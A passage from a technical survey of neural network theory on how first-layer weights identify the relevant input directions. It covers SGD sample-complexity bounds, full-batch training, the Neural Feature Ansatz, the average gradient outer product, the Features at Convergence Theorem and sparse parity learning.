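The limit arises because the squared error contains the square of the network's output, which gives the gradient a component along the current weights. This component acts like weight decay of random strength. At a batch size of d^(ℓ/2), the best learning rate is already of order one, and at larger rates the random decay overwhelms the pull towards u.

The correlation loss, −y f(x), leaves out the square of the output. Arnaboldi and colleagues used it to increase the batch size to nearly d^(ℓ−1) and reduce the number of steps to a power of log d. In simulations with ℓ = 3, training escaped the initial plateau sooner with the correlation loss than with the squared error, but the correlation loss is poor for fitting the target afterwards. The proofs cover one hidden unit and one relevant direction, with weights rescaled to length one after every step. Arnaboldi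 and colleagues expect the same behaviour in larger networks and support this with simulations.

### A lower bound for ordinary SGD

These results leave open whether a deeper network, or SGD without the rescaling, could find the subspace with less data. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved a lower bound for any network of the form h(W1 x) trained by SGD with one fresh example per step.

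The argument compares training to a random walk. For a single hidden unit, each step subtracts η a_t x_t from the weights, where x_t is the current input and a_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's summed input. If a_t were a constant a, the weights would follow a random walk with independent steps. After T steps, the component along u would be about ηa√T and the total length about ηa√(dT). Their ratio is about 1/√d for any T, the same as at the start.

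In real training a_t depends on the example, which gives the walk a drift towards u. For a target with information exponent k, the drift per step is at most about d^(−(k−1)/2) in units of ηa while the overlap remains near 1/√d. After T steps the drift totals at most about T d^(−(k−1)/2), while the random part is about √T. The drift becomes visible when the two are equal, at T = d^(k−1). For k = 1 this argument gives nothing useful, but a variant shows that SGD still needs about d examples. The lower bound is therefore d^max(k−1, 1), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work that Arnaboldi and colleagues build on gives matching upper bounds for weak recovery with one hidden unit.

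Barzilai and Shamir measure alignment by the norm of the product of the projections onto the row space of W1 and the relevant subspace. This norm is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so it is 1 if they share even one direction, and a value near 1/√d means that the first layer has not found any relevant direction. The largest principal angle, by contrast, is small only if every relevant direction is close to the row space.

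For the same reason, the measure only makes sense for narrow layers. When the first layer has as many units as inputs, the measure is 1 before training because containment is trivial. The general theorem requires d to exceed the square of the width times other factors, so with 10,000 inputs it covers at most about 100 units. For networks with one hidden layer trained on the correlation loss, Barzilai and Shamir apply the argument to each unit separately. This allows the width to be any fixed power of d, and each unit still remains almost perpendicular to the target's direction.

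The theorem also assumes that rare examples with very large slopes don't dominate the walk. Barzilai and Shamir prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a single-index target, but it remains an assumption for deep networks. They allow learning rates up to about 1/√d, larger than earlier proofs allowed. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but not the number of examples.

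The exponent also doesn't measure the size of the coefficients. For the sine of a sum of s inputs, the first coefficient is √s e^(−s/2). It is 0.18 for five inputs and 0.002 for fifteen, although the exponent is 1 in both cases. If the sum runs over all d inputs, Barzilai and Shamir show that SGD on the correlation loss makes almost no progress for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if the hidden units compute sines. Training on the five-input sine task succeeded partly because the sum had so few inputs.

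### Reusing the data

The lower bound applies to training with fresh examples and the correlation loss. Several results from 2026 show that full-batch training can succeed with close to d examples, the smallest order possible for most targets.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied a single unit and the target (u·x)², for which ℓ = 2 and SGD on fresh examples needs about d log d of them. Full-batch training on the correlation loss, with the weights kept at length one, turned out to be no better. It turns the weights towards the top eigenvector of

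(2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_i^T.

The target's direction, u, contributes an eigenvalue of 6 to this matrix. The largest of n labels is roughly 2 log n, and the input for that example has a squared length of about d, so that one example contributes roughly 4d log n / n. With d = 10,000 and n = 20,000, this is about 20, so the weights turn towards the extreme example instead of u.

Capping the quadratic at large values, in both the target and the network, removes these extremes. About d examples are then enough for weak recovery, while SGD on fresh examples still needs d log d. With the squared error and small starting weights, Kovačević and colleagues also proved strong recovery in about log d steps. For 10,000 inputs, log d is about 9, so reusing examples could reduce the number needed only modestly, depending on the constants.

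Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest result for several directions in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. They trained the first layer on the full batch from very small weights, then fit the output weights on a second dataset. While the output is still close to zero, each step approximately multiplies every unit's weights by a matrix like the one above, with the labels replaced by the slopes of the loss. The old weights drop out of the update only if the learning rate times the weight decay is one, which is far stronger decay than ordinary training uses.

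This matrix has one large eigenvalue for each relevant direction, between 1/κ and 1, and noise eigenvalues of about √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of examples. With 10,000 inputs, a million examples and κ = 1, the large eigenvalues are 1 and the noise eigenvalues are about 0.1. A unit whose weight vector has length one starts with a component of about 0.01 along a relevant direction and almost all its length elsewhere. Each step leaves the relevant part unchanged and reduces the rest to about a tenth, so after four steps the relevant part is about a hundred times as large as the rest.

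Sampling error makes the eigenvectors deviate from the true directions by about √(d/n), so roughly a tenth of the weight remains outside the relevant subspace no matter how many steps follow.

Training the first layer for too many steps does harm if the relevant directions differ in strength. With κ = 2, the weakest direction halves relative to the strongest at every step, so after ten steps it is about a thousandth as large as it would be with equal strengths. Eventually all units point the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the first layer after about √(log d) steps, when the noise has faded but the units still span the whole subspace. By their formula, a single step requires about d² examples.

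The theorem requires a suitable loss. With the squared error, the sum of the fourth Hermite polynomials of two inputs has an information exponent of 4. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, limits the influence of large labels. The limited labels correlate with z² − 1, so the matrix reveals both directions. An information exponent of 4 is therefore an obstacle to gradient training only with a particular loss and way of using the data.

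In a test with quadratic units, two relevant inputs and the Adam optimizer, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grew more slowly than a fixed power of d, as the theory predicts. The experiment measured the error, used batches of 32 and trained both layers together, so it doesn't directly test the mechanism in the proof.

### Directions that appear one after another

For the target x1 + x2 + x1² + x2², no fixed number of steps was enough to learn the direction x1 − x2. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analysed what happens to such directions when full-batch training continues. They call a direction easy if some function of the label, together with the other directions, predicts its average value, and hard otherwise. If swapping x1 and x2 leaves the target unchanged, x1 − x2 is hard.

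During the first few steps, the weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions. If n/d exceeds a threshold, the loss then develops downward curvature along a hard direction. Montanari and Wang proved when this curvature appears. Their claim that training then follows that direction, after a number of steps that grows with log d, rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

For one unit with the smooth GeLU activation and the target (u·x)², the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per input. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs agreed well with this prediction. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per input, about a twelfth as many.

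Because of this delay, someone who inspects the first layer as soon as the training loss drops can find no sign of the relevant direction. In a run with 5,000 inputs and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell first, while the unit's weights stayed nearly perpendicular to u and the test loss barely changed. The weights turned toward u only later.

Directions can also become detectable one after another as the dataset grows. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) studied sums of functions of single directions, where the i-th term's strength is proportional to i^(−γ). The i-th direction becomes detectable at about i^(2γ) d examples. With γ = 1, the tenth direction needs a hundred times as much data as the first. A spectral method achieves this rate, and they interpret the method as gradient descent on the first layer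 with a very small learning rate and a modified loss. The first layer of a network trained on limited data may therefore show the strong directions clearly but show no trace of the weak ones.

All of these results assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) shows that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, one full-batch step can add a direction that correlates poorly with the one the target depends on, even with many examples.

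### Two opposite effects of batch size

Large batches help the first layer find the relevant subspace in few steps, whereas in the fifteen-input experiment small batches helped clear the weights outside it. These findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training, and because the advantage of large batches is only in the number of steps. On fresh data, large batches need at least as many examples in total as small ones, and can need many more.

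Sampling noise has opposite effects at the two stages. While the first layer is still searching, each SGD step adds random weight in every irrelevant direction, with a squared size proportional to η²/B for batch size B. Near a solution of the two-weight model, noise removes the imbalance between the layers at a rate also proportional to η²/B. The effects differ because removing the imbalance requires an output weight that noise can disturb and residuals that push the network's output back. Most analyses of the search hold the output weights fixed, and the correlation loss has no such residuals.

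In a linear network with fixed output weights, training cannot clear the columns of W1 for irrelevant inputs at any batch size, because updates change each of those columns only along the vector of output weights.

| | Finding the subspace | Clearing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | grows without limit | fifteen in the main experiment |
| Stage of training | from random weights | after the loss has levelled off |
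| Weights that change | mostly the first layer only | all layers |
| Examples | fresh at each step, or the full batch | a fixed set, in small batches |
| Label noise | not needed | needed for lasting residuals |

No published study seems to have tested both effects in one network. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, since the same full-batch steps turn the weights towards the relevant subspace and suppress most of their components outside it. But that suppression depends on very strong weight decay, not on small batches. A direct test would train all layers of a network with several hundred inputs on noisy labels, vary the batch size, and track both the angle to the relevant subspace and the norm of the irrelevant columns. It could also switch from large to small batches once the first layer has aligned, to see whether a single training run can produce both effects.

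## First-layer weights compared with the network's gradients

The results so far compare W1 with targets that researchers chose. When a network is trained on real data, researchers don't know the relevant directions in advance, but they can measure how the network's output responds to its inputs. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) summarizes this response, and a widely used conjecture holds that training makes the first layer match the AGOP.

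### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the conjecture, which later papers call the Neural Feature Ansatz. An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution. For the first layer, the assumption is that after training

W1^T W1 ∝ AGOP^α

for some power α greater than zero, where ∝ means "proportional to". The original version used α = 1. It also covered every later layer, using gradients with respect to that layer's input. Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.

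If the relation holds exactly, the two matrices have the same null space and order directions by strength in the same way. The first layer then puts no weight on any direction along which the output has zero slope at every data point, and its strongest directions are the ones the output responds to most. A reader could therefore learn from W1 alone what the whole network responds to on the data.

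Whether the ansatz holds depends on the matrix M in AGOP = W1^T M W1, where M is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the hidden units' summed inputs. If M is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ansatz holds with α = 1. In the linear network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), all entries of M are equal, and the ansatz fails. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole and Mitliagkas, 2024) shows that the correlation between W1^T W1 and the AGOP is equivalent to an alignment between these gradients and the left singular vectors of W1. Roughly, the later layers must respond most to the combinations of hidden units that W1 drives most strongly. The paper proves that this alignment occurs in certain high-dimensional settings.

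Agreement between the matrices is not by itself evidence that the first layer has learned anything about the target, because an untrained W1 can produce it too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider any fixed W1 followed by infinitely wide ReLU layers with random weights. They prove that, for standard normal inputs, the expected gradient outer product is proportional to W1^T W1. The random weights have mean zero, so the terms that link different hidden units average out and M becomes a multiple of the identity.

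### The original evidence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The correlations between W1^T W1 and the AGOP were 0.993 for five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The strongest eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same when plotted as images.

They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, where the median correlation was above 0.85. As a control, they correlated each trained Gram matrix with the one from before training, and these correlations were consistently lower. The gap was smaller in the first layer than in later ones, which they attribute to the first layer's smaller matrices.

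The starting weights matter for interpreting these figures. In the tabular experiments, the first-layer weights started with a standard deviation of 0.0001, about a thousandth of PyTorch's default for a layer with 29 inputs. For the rosy-cheeks network, the standard deviation was 0.000001. For the tabular datasets, the researchers also subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones before computing the Gram matrix.

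These choices remove most of the random weight that training could otherwise leave in irrelevant directions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that non-zero starting weights add a term that breaks exact proportionality, and they found higher correlations when the weights started near zero. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, by Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), also describes small starting weights as the setting in which the ansatz holds. The evidence therefore mainly concerns what training adds to the first layer.

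The proofs for a trained first layer have similar limits. They assume W1 starts at zero, and they cover only one training example, one step of gradient descent, or very wide linear networks with one hidden layer.

### What a correlation can hide

A correlation between two matrices treats each as a list of entries. Cosine similarity, which is closely related, divides the inner product of the two lists by the product of their norms. Both measures depend mostly on the largest entries, so they can be close to one even if much of the first layer's weight lies in directions that the network ignores.

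The rosy cheeks network had 64 units in its first layer, so W1^T W1 had at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose a network of this size responds to only one direction, and W1^T W1 has an eigenvalue of 1 along that direction and 0.02 along each of 63 others. The cosine similarity between W1^T W1 and the AGOP is then 0.99, even though the 63 irrelevant directions account for 56 percent of the sum of squared weights. This is a calculated example, not a finding about the CelebA networks, but it shows that a correlation of 0.99 doesn't establish that the first layer excludes irrelevant directions.

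A high cosine similarity may also have little to do with training. In one experiment by Tansley and colleagues, with five linear layers and PyTorch's default starting weights, the similarity between W1^T W1 and the suitable power of the AGOP was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards. The starting value is probably high because both matrices have large diagonal entries of similar size, and it is a more useful baseline than zero.

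A high correlation also does not determine α. A rank-one matrix is proportional to all of its positive powers, so if one direction dominates the AGOP, almost any α fits well. This may be why α = 1 worked on the CelebA tasks even though the theory of linear networks gives smaller values.

### Balanced linear networks and the exponent 1/L

For a linear network with two layers, f(x) = W2W1x, the gradient is the same everywhere and

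AGOP = W1^T W2^T W2 W1.

If the layers are balanced, W2^T W2 = W1W1^T, so the AGOP, W1^T W2^T W2 W1, equals (W1^T W1)². The Gram matrix W1^T W1 is therefore the square root of the AGOP, and α = 1/2.

Tansley and colleagues extend this to L layers by starting at the output. Balance between the last two layers turns W_(L−1)^T W_L^T W_L W_(L−1) into the square of W_(L−1)^T W_(L−1). Balance with the layer before turns the next product into a cube, and so on down to the first layer. The result is

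AGOP = (W1^T W1)^L, so W1^T W1 = AGOP^(1/L).

If the layers start balanced, training in vanishingly small steps without weight decay keeps them balanced, so the relation holds throughout training. *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), credits earlier work on matrix recovery with finding the same dependence on depth.

The exponent affects how much the eigenvalues of W1^T W1 differ between strong and weak directions. If the output is ten times as steep along one direction as along another, the corresponding eigenvalues of the AGOP differ by a factor of 100, but those of W1^T W1 differ by a factor of 10 with two layers and only 2.5 with five. A direction with a thousandth of the largest slope has an eigenvalue in W1^T W1 that is 0.001 times the largest with two layers and 0.06 times with five. A cutoff that separates weak directions from strong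 ones at one depth may therefore fail at another, although directions with zero slope still get zero weight. Networks with a single output don't have this problem because their AGOP has rank one.

If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance as e^(−2λt). Tansley and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between W1^T W1 and AGOP^(1/L) that falls as e^(−2λt/L). With five layers, this bound takes five times as long as the imbalance to fall by a given factor. In their experiments, the difference between the two matrices also shrank more slowly in deeper networks.

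The experiments used linear layers followed by a ReLU layer. With balanced starting weights, α = 1/L gave the best agreement at every level of weight decay tested, but with default starting weights it did so only if weight decay was strong enough. The AGOP was computed for the linear layers alone, so the results support the exponent for linear layers inside a larger network, not for the response of the whole network.

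### A small ReLU network that breaks the ansatz

With a nonlinear activation, the ansatz can fail even when the network computes its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues use the target

f(x) = [x1]_+ + [x2]_+,

where the subscript + denotes the ReLU and the inputs fall into each quadrant of the plane equally often. A network with two hidden units, rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1 computes it exactly. Its Gram matrix W1^T W1 is the identity.

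The slope in x1 is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and the same goes for x2. (The paper prints the condition as x1 > 1, but its final matrix is correct for x1 > 0.) Each slope is 1 half the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected gradient matrix is

(1/4) × [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The matrix has eigenvalues 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). The output changes faster along (1, 1) because x1 and x2 rise together and their effects add, whereas along (1, −1) their effects partly cancel. Because the eigenvalues remain unequal when raised to any positive power, no positive power of the matrix is proportional to the identity.

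Every network with only two hidden units and no biases that computes the target has zeros off the diagonal of W1^T W1. The target has kinks along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and each hidden unit has to produce one of them. These networks can therefore differ only in how their units are scaled, which affects only the diagonal entries.

The first layer still identifies the relevant subspace, which here is the whole plane. If the data had thirteen more inputs that don't affect the target, a network whose first-layer columns for them were zero would satisfy exclusion in its strong form, and the ansatz would still fail. The ansatz requires the first layer both to identify the correct subspace and to weight the directions within it in the same proportions as the AGOP.

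This failure barely lowers the usual similarity measures. The cosine similarity between the identity and the expected gradient matrix is 0.89, and with α = 1/2 it is 0.97. The Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1, because it first subtracts each matrix's average entry, and [[2, 1], [1, 2]] is the identity with 1 added to every entry.

A wider network can satisfy the ansatz only because of a hidden unit that has no effect on the output. Tansley and colleagues add a third hidden unit with the row (1, 1) and an output weight of zero. The Gram matrix becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1. Training with weight decay would shrink the unit's weights to zero, and the ansatz would no longer hold.

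### A close fit with the wrong gradients

W1 and the AGOP both describe the learned function, so a match between them does not show that W1 reflects the target's gradients. The learned function may fit the target closely and still have different gradients. Beaglehole and colleagues distinguish the AGOP of a trained model from the expected gradient outer product of the target, which depends only on the target and the input distribution.

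Tansley and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with the target

(1/n) cos(n²x1) + x2.

When n = 10 and x1 is uniform between −π and π, the target's slope in x1 is −10 sin(100x1), which has a mean square of 50, and its slope in x2 is always 1. The target's AGOP is therefore diagonal, with entries 50 and 1. A network that computes just x2 is never off by more than 0.1, but its AGOP has diagonal entries 0 and 1, so the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.02. As n grows, both the error and the similarity go to zero.

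The network with the single row (0, 1) satisfies the ansatz and excludes every direction that doesn't affect its output. But it also leaves out x1, even though the target's average squared slope is far larger in x1 than in x2. So the target can depend on an input with an empty column even when the prediction error is small. Gradients also measure steepness, not the size of an effect. The target has a large slope in x1, but x1 can change it by at most 0.2, so someone interested in prediction might reasonably ignore x1.

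### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues looked for a relation like the ansatz that they could prove. They start from a point where training with weight decay has settled, so that the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to W1 is zero. Let δ_i be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to W1x_i. The condition is then

λW1 + (1/n) Σ δ_i x_i^T = 0.

Multiplying from the left by W1^T turns the first term into λW1^T W1. By the chain rule, W1^T δ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input, written ∇ℓ_i. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

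W1^T W1 = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ℓ_i x_i^T.

The derivation makes no assumptions about depth, activation function or data, and the formula has no exponent to choose. With half the squared error as the loss, it becomes

W1^T W1 = (1/(nλ)) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇f(x_i) x_i^T.

The right side combines the network's gradients with the inputs and weights each example by its remaining error. The two-weight model f(x) = abx provides a check on the theorem. If the target is βx, the input has a mean square of 1, and β is greater than λ, then the penalized solution has ab = β − λ and the remaining error is λx. The right side is then ab, so the theorem gives a² = ab, which is the balance between layers that weight decay produces.

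Each column of the matrix on the right is a combination of gradients of f, so the row space of W1 lies in the relevant subspace of f. Weight decay therefore guarantees that, once training settles, W1 puts no weight on directions orthogonal to that subspace. Because the matrix is symmetric, the row space also lies in the span of the training inputs, so W1 puts no weight on a direction in which every training example has a zero component.

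Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the relation on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They used standard starting weights and weight decay of 0.0001, and averaged the results over five runs. At the end of training, W^T W generally correlated more strongly across the layers with the FACT matrix than with either the AGOP or a variant of the AGOP that uses gradients of the loss.

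FACT is an identity at any point where the gradient is zero, so its correlation mainly measures how close training has come to such a point, and this comparison is not quite a test of two competing hypotheses. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply to nearly perfect only towards the end. FACT also requires the labels and some weight decay. It explains why the weights have the form they do, but it reproduces W1^T W1, which can be computed directly from W1, so it adds no information about which inputs are relevant if W1 is already available.

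FACT helps explain why the ansatz often works. For a class of kernel models, which predict from similarities between inputs, both matrices are sums over pairs of training examples. The sums are closely related but weight the pairs differently. If the weights are nearly proportional, the matrices agree, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that this happens in modular arithmetic.

### When most of the data lie at one point

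The same researchers constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails badly. It has four inputs and the target

τx1x2 + x3x4,

where τ is small. Nearly all examples are the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, an example instead has each input drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer whose units square their summed input.

At (1, 1, 0, 0), the target's gradient is (τ, τ, 0, 0). The slope in x3 equals x4 and the slope in x4 equals x3, so both are zero there. Almost all the gradients in the average therefore point towards x1 and x2. But the weights have to produce the function itself, and x3x4 needs larger weights than x1x2 because its coefficient is much larger.

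Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the experiment with τ = 0.02 and p = 0.00001. For a network that computes this target exactly with the smallest possible weights, one can calculate both matrices. The AGOP's diagonal entry for x1 is about 24 times its entry for x3, while in W1^T W1 the diagonal entry for x3 is about 14 times the entry for x1. In the trained network, which had ten hidden units, the cosine similarity with W1^T W1 was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP. They also prove that, for any fixed power α, suitable settings can bring the similarity between W1^T W1 and AGOP^α arbitrarily close to zero.

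All four inputs are relevant, and both matrices have rank four in the exact solution, so they again differ in how strongly they weight the inputs, not in the subspace. This difference comes from the choice of examples over which the gradients are averaged. Averaging the gradients of the same function over only the random examples makes x3 and x4 dominate the AGOP as well, and raises its cosine similarity with W1^T W1 to about 0.86.

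### Reading the gradients instead of the weights

The AGOP is also a way to interpret a network directly, whether or not the ansatz holds.

| | W1^T W1 | AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | the first-layer weights | outputs for chosen inputs |
| Cancellation in later layers | not visible | included |
| Rescaling W1 and compensating in the next layer | changes the matrix | no effect |
| Choice of inputs | no effect | can reverse the ranking |

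One can estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly in turn and recording how the output changes. With d inputs, this takes d + 1 evaluations per data point, or 27,649 for one of the CelebA photographs. If the weights are available, the usual training software computes the gradient much faster.

Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, studied how much of W1 an algorithm can recover from a network's outputs. Every gradient lies in the row space of W1, so enough different gradients may span all of it. Jayaram et al. prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, an algorithm can recover at least half the dimensions of this space from the outputs of a deep ReLU network. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the whole space for reasonably wide networks, both random and trained on MNIST, but not for very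 thin ones. In one successful case, the first weight matrix had rank 80.

Under full recovery, the gradients span the entire row space of W1, so the output must respond somewhere to every direction on which W1 puts weight. The linear network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) fails this condition. It cancels x2 everywhere, so its gradients span only one of the row space's two dimensions. In ReLU networks, different inputs activate different units, so cancellation at every point is harder. Small eigenvalues of the AGOP may therefore be more common than exact zeros, and one has to decide how small a response counts as irrelevant.

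Sampling only the training data can miss such a response. The earlier ReLU network with rows (−1, 0), (1, −1/2) and (1, 1/2) outputs exactly x1 wherever |x2| is smaller than 2|x1|. If all the training data lie in that region, the AGOP gives x2 a value of zero. On standard normal inputs, about 30 percent of the points fall outside the region, and the AGOP value for x2 is about 2 percent of the value for x1. In W1^T W1, the corresponding figure is 17 percent. The weights overstate the importance of x2 on typical inputs, but they are a sign that the network may respond to it outside the training data.

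### Recovering the subspace without a first layer

The AGOP requires only a function with gradients, so it also works for models without a first layer, such as kernel ridge regression. This method predicts an output as a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. The similarity function, called the kernel, is fixed in advance, so the method does not learn which directions to weight more heavily.

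Radhakrishnan and colleagues added this ability with the recursive feature machine. It fits a kernel regression, computes the AGOP of the result, uses that matrix to stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most, and repeats. On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvectors of the resulting matrix and of a neural network's first-layer Gram matrix had a correlation above 0.99. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP in this procedure with FACT and got an average accuracy of 85.2 percent on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.1 percent using the AGOP and 83.7 percent for kernel regression without learned directions.

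Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (May 2026) that the first step of this procedure can find the relevant subspace before the model predicts well. Their target is a polynomial in r directions, and each of the d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With somewhat more than d^p examples, kernel regression learns the part of the target up to degree p and misses the rest. If that part varies along all r relevant directions, the top r eigenvectors of the AGOP span nearly the correct subspace.

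One of their test targets is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is a single linear combination of the inputs. The linear term is enough to reveal the direction, but accurate prediction also requires the degree-four term, because a model that has learned only the linear term misses about half of the target's variance. With d = 100 inputs and constants left out, recovering the direction takes on the order of d^1.5, or 1,000, examples, while accurate prediction takes d⁴, or 100 million.

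Experiments with 100 inputs showed the same pattern. As the number of examples grew, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the test error remained relatively large. Repeating the recursive feature machine's procedure then reduced both.

The theorem also requires that the relevant subspace not be concentrated too heavily on any single input, so it doesn't cover a target that depends on x1 alone. Zhu and colleagues tested directions involving only about four of the 100 inputs and concluded that recovery probably works in more cases than the theorem guarantees.

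The result also matters for neural networks, because very wide networks with a commonly used scaling of their starting weights behave much like kernel regression, and their first-layer weights hardly change during training. W1 would then stay almost random and contain no information about the target, but the AGOP could still identify the relevant subspace.

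## Sparse parity and modular addition: knowing the inputs without knowing the function

Even after finding the relevant inputs from the weights or the gradients, we may still not know what the network does with them. Two tasks with known answers let us study these questions separately. Sparse parity depends on only a few inputs, which we can hope to identify from W1. Since every input matters in modular addition, any information in W1 must be in the pattern of the weights.

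### Why parity hides its inputs

In a sparse parity task, each of d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label y is the product of k of them. Changing any one of these k inputs flips the label, yet none of them predicts it alone. For example, if y = x1x2, then yx1 = x2, because x1² = 1. Since x2 averages to zero, x1 has no correlation with y. More generally, the product of any set of inputs has zero correlation with y unless the set consists of exactly those k inputs. When k = 4, the product of a set containing only three of the four has zero correlation with y, just like the product of a set containing none of them.

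A small dataset nevertheless contains enough information to identify the right set. With d = 50 and k = 4, there are 230,300 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right one. The obstacle is computation. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) recounts that a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data needs on the order of d^k such averages.

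### Weights that grow before the error falls

Barak and colleagues found that many networks still learn small parities. They tested 15 configurations, including ReLU networks with only ten hidden units, on 10 to 30 inputs with k between 2 and 4. With a suitable learning rate, each configuration reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 runs. In most of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

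If this were a random search, some runs would succeed early by luck, but none did in a million runs. Barak and colleagues instead trace the success to a small signal in the gradient. Consider one ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1, trained on the correlation loss. The slope of the loss in weight i is minus the average of yx_i, where yx_i counts as zero when the unit is inactive. For a relevant input, yx_i is a product of k − 1 inputs, and for an irrelevant one it is a product of k + 1. The unit is active when most inputs are 1, and its activity correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

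With 51 inputs and k = 2, the average slope has size 0.056 for relevant weights and 0.001 for irrelevant ones. With k = 4, the sizes are 0.0011 and 0.00007. Sampling noise is as large as the relevant slope at about 160 examples for k = 2 and 380,000 for k = 4. The argument works only for even k, because this unit's activity has no correlation with a product of an even number of inputs. The paper's convergence theorem for ReLU networks also requires even k, as well as special starting weights and batches of order d^k. The experiments succeeded without these conditions, even with one example per step.

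A simpler network shows why the error falls so late. Its output is the product of k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs, with one relevant input per group. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for weights on irrelevant inputs, while the weight on each relevant input grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w follows dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The table applies this to three groups of 101 inputs, with accuracies calculated using a normal approximation, not measured.

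| Time t | Relevant weights | Irrelevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 50.7% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 52.8% |
| 0.91 | 11 | 1 | 69.3% |
| 0.95 | 21 | 1 | 94.8% |
| 0.97 | 31 | 1 | 99.7% |

The relevant weights have tripled before the accuracy reaches 51 percent, so someone reading W1 could find the right inputs while the network still performs at chance. The layer shows alignment but not exclusion, because the irrelevant weights never shrink. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which can be measured without knowing the relevant inputs. It showed gradual progress during the plateau and distinguished this training from training on pure noise.

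These runs used new examples at every step. When networks were instead trained on a limited dataset with weight decay, they first fitted the training examples and generalized only much later, a delay known as grokking.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) examines how precise the gradients need to be, using units that each receive a small pool of inputs instead of all of them. If a pool contains all but one of the relevant inputs, the missing one produces a large gradient. With enough such units, a single round of gradients identifies the relevant inputs for any parity of k inputs. This result concerns the gradients, not the weights of a trained network.

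### Finding the support with kernels

Recursive kernel methods can also find the relevant inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested two versions of the recursive feature machine, one using the AGOP and the other using FACT, on a task with 50 inputs. After five rounds, both produced nearly the same feature matrix, concentrated on the relevant inputs.

| Relevant inputs k | Training examples | Possible sets of k inputs |
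|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 230,300 |

In each case, the methods used fewer examples than there are possible sets of inputs, but far more than are needed in principle to identify the right set from the labels. With 25,000 examples and k = 4, the FACT version went through a sudden transition like the one in neural networks.

### The same two inputs under AND, OR and XOR

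The set of relevant inputs determines the whole function if the target is already known to be a parity, but otherwise it leaves many possible functions. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) makes the same distinction for parity, where a network has to identify the relevant coordinates and also compute their product.

Two inputs are enough to show that knowing which inputs matter is different from knowing the function. Let 1 stand for true and −1 for false. AND is true if both inputs are true, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. XOR is the parity x1x2 with its sign reversed. All three functions depend on both inputs, but only through their sum s = x1 + x2.

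| s | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A network with two ReLU units can compute any of them with the same first layer. Both units have weights (1, 1), and their biases are 2 and 0, so the output is

f = −1 + v1[s + 2]_+ + v2[s]_+.

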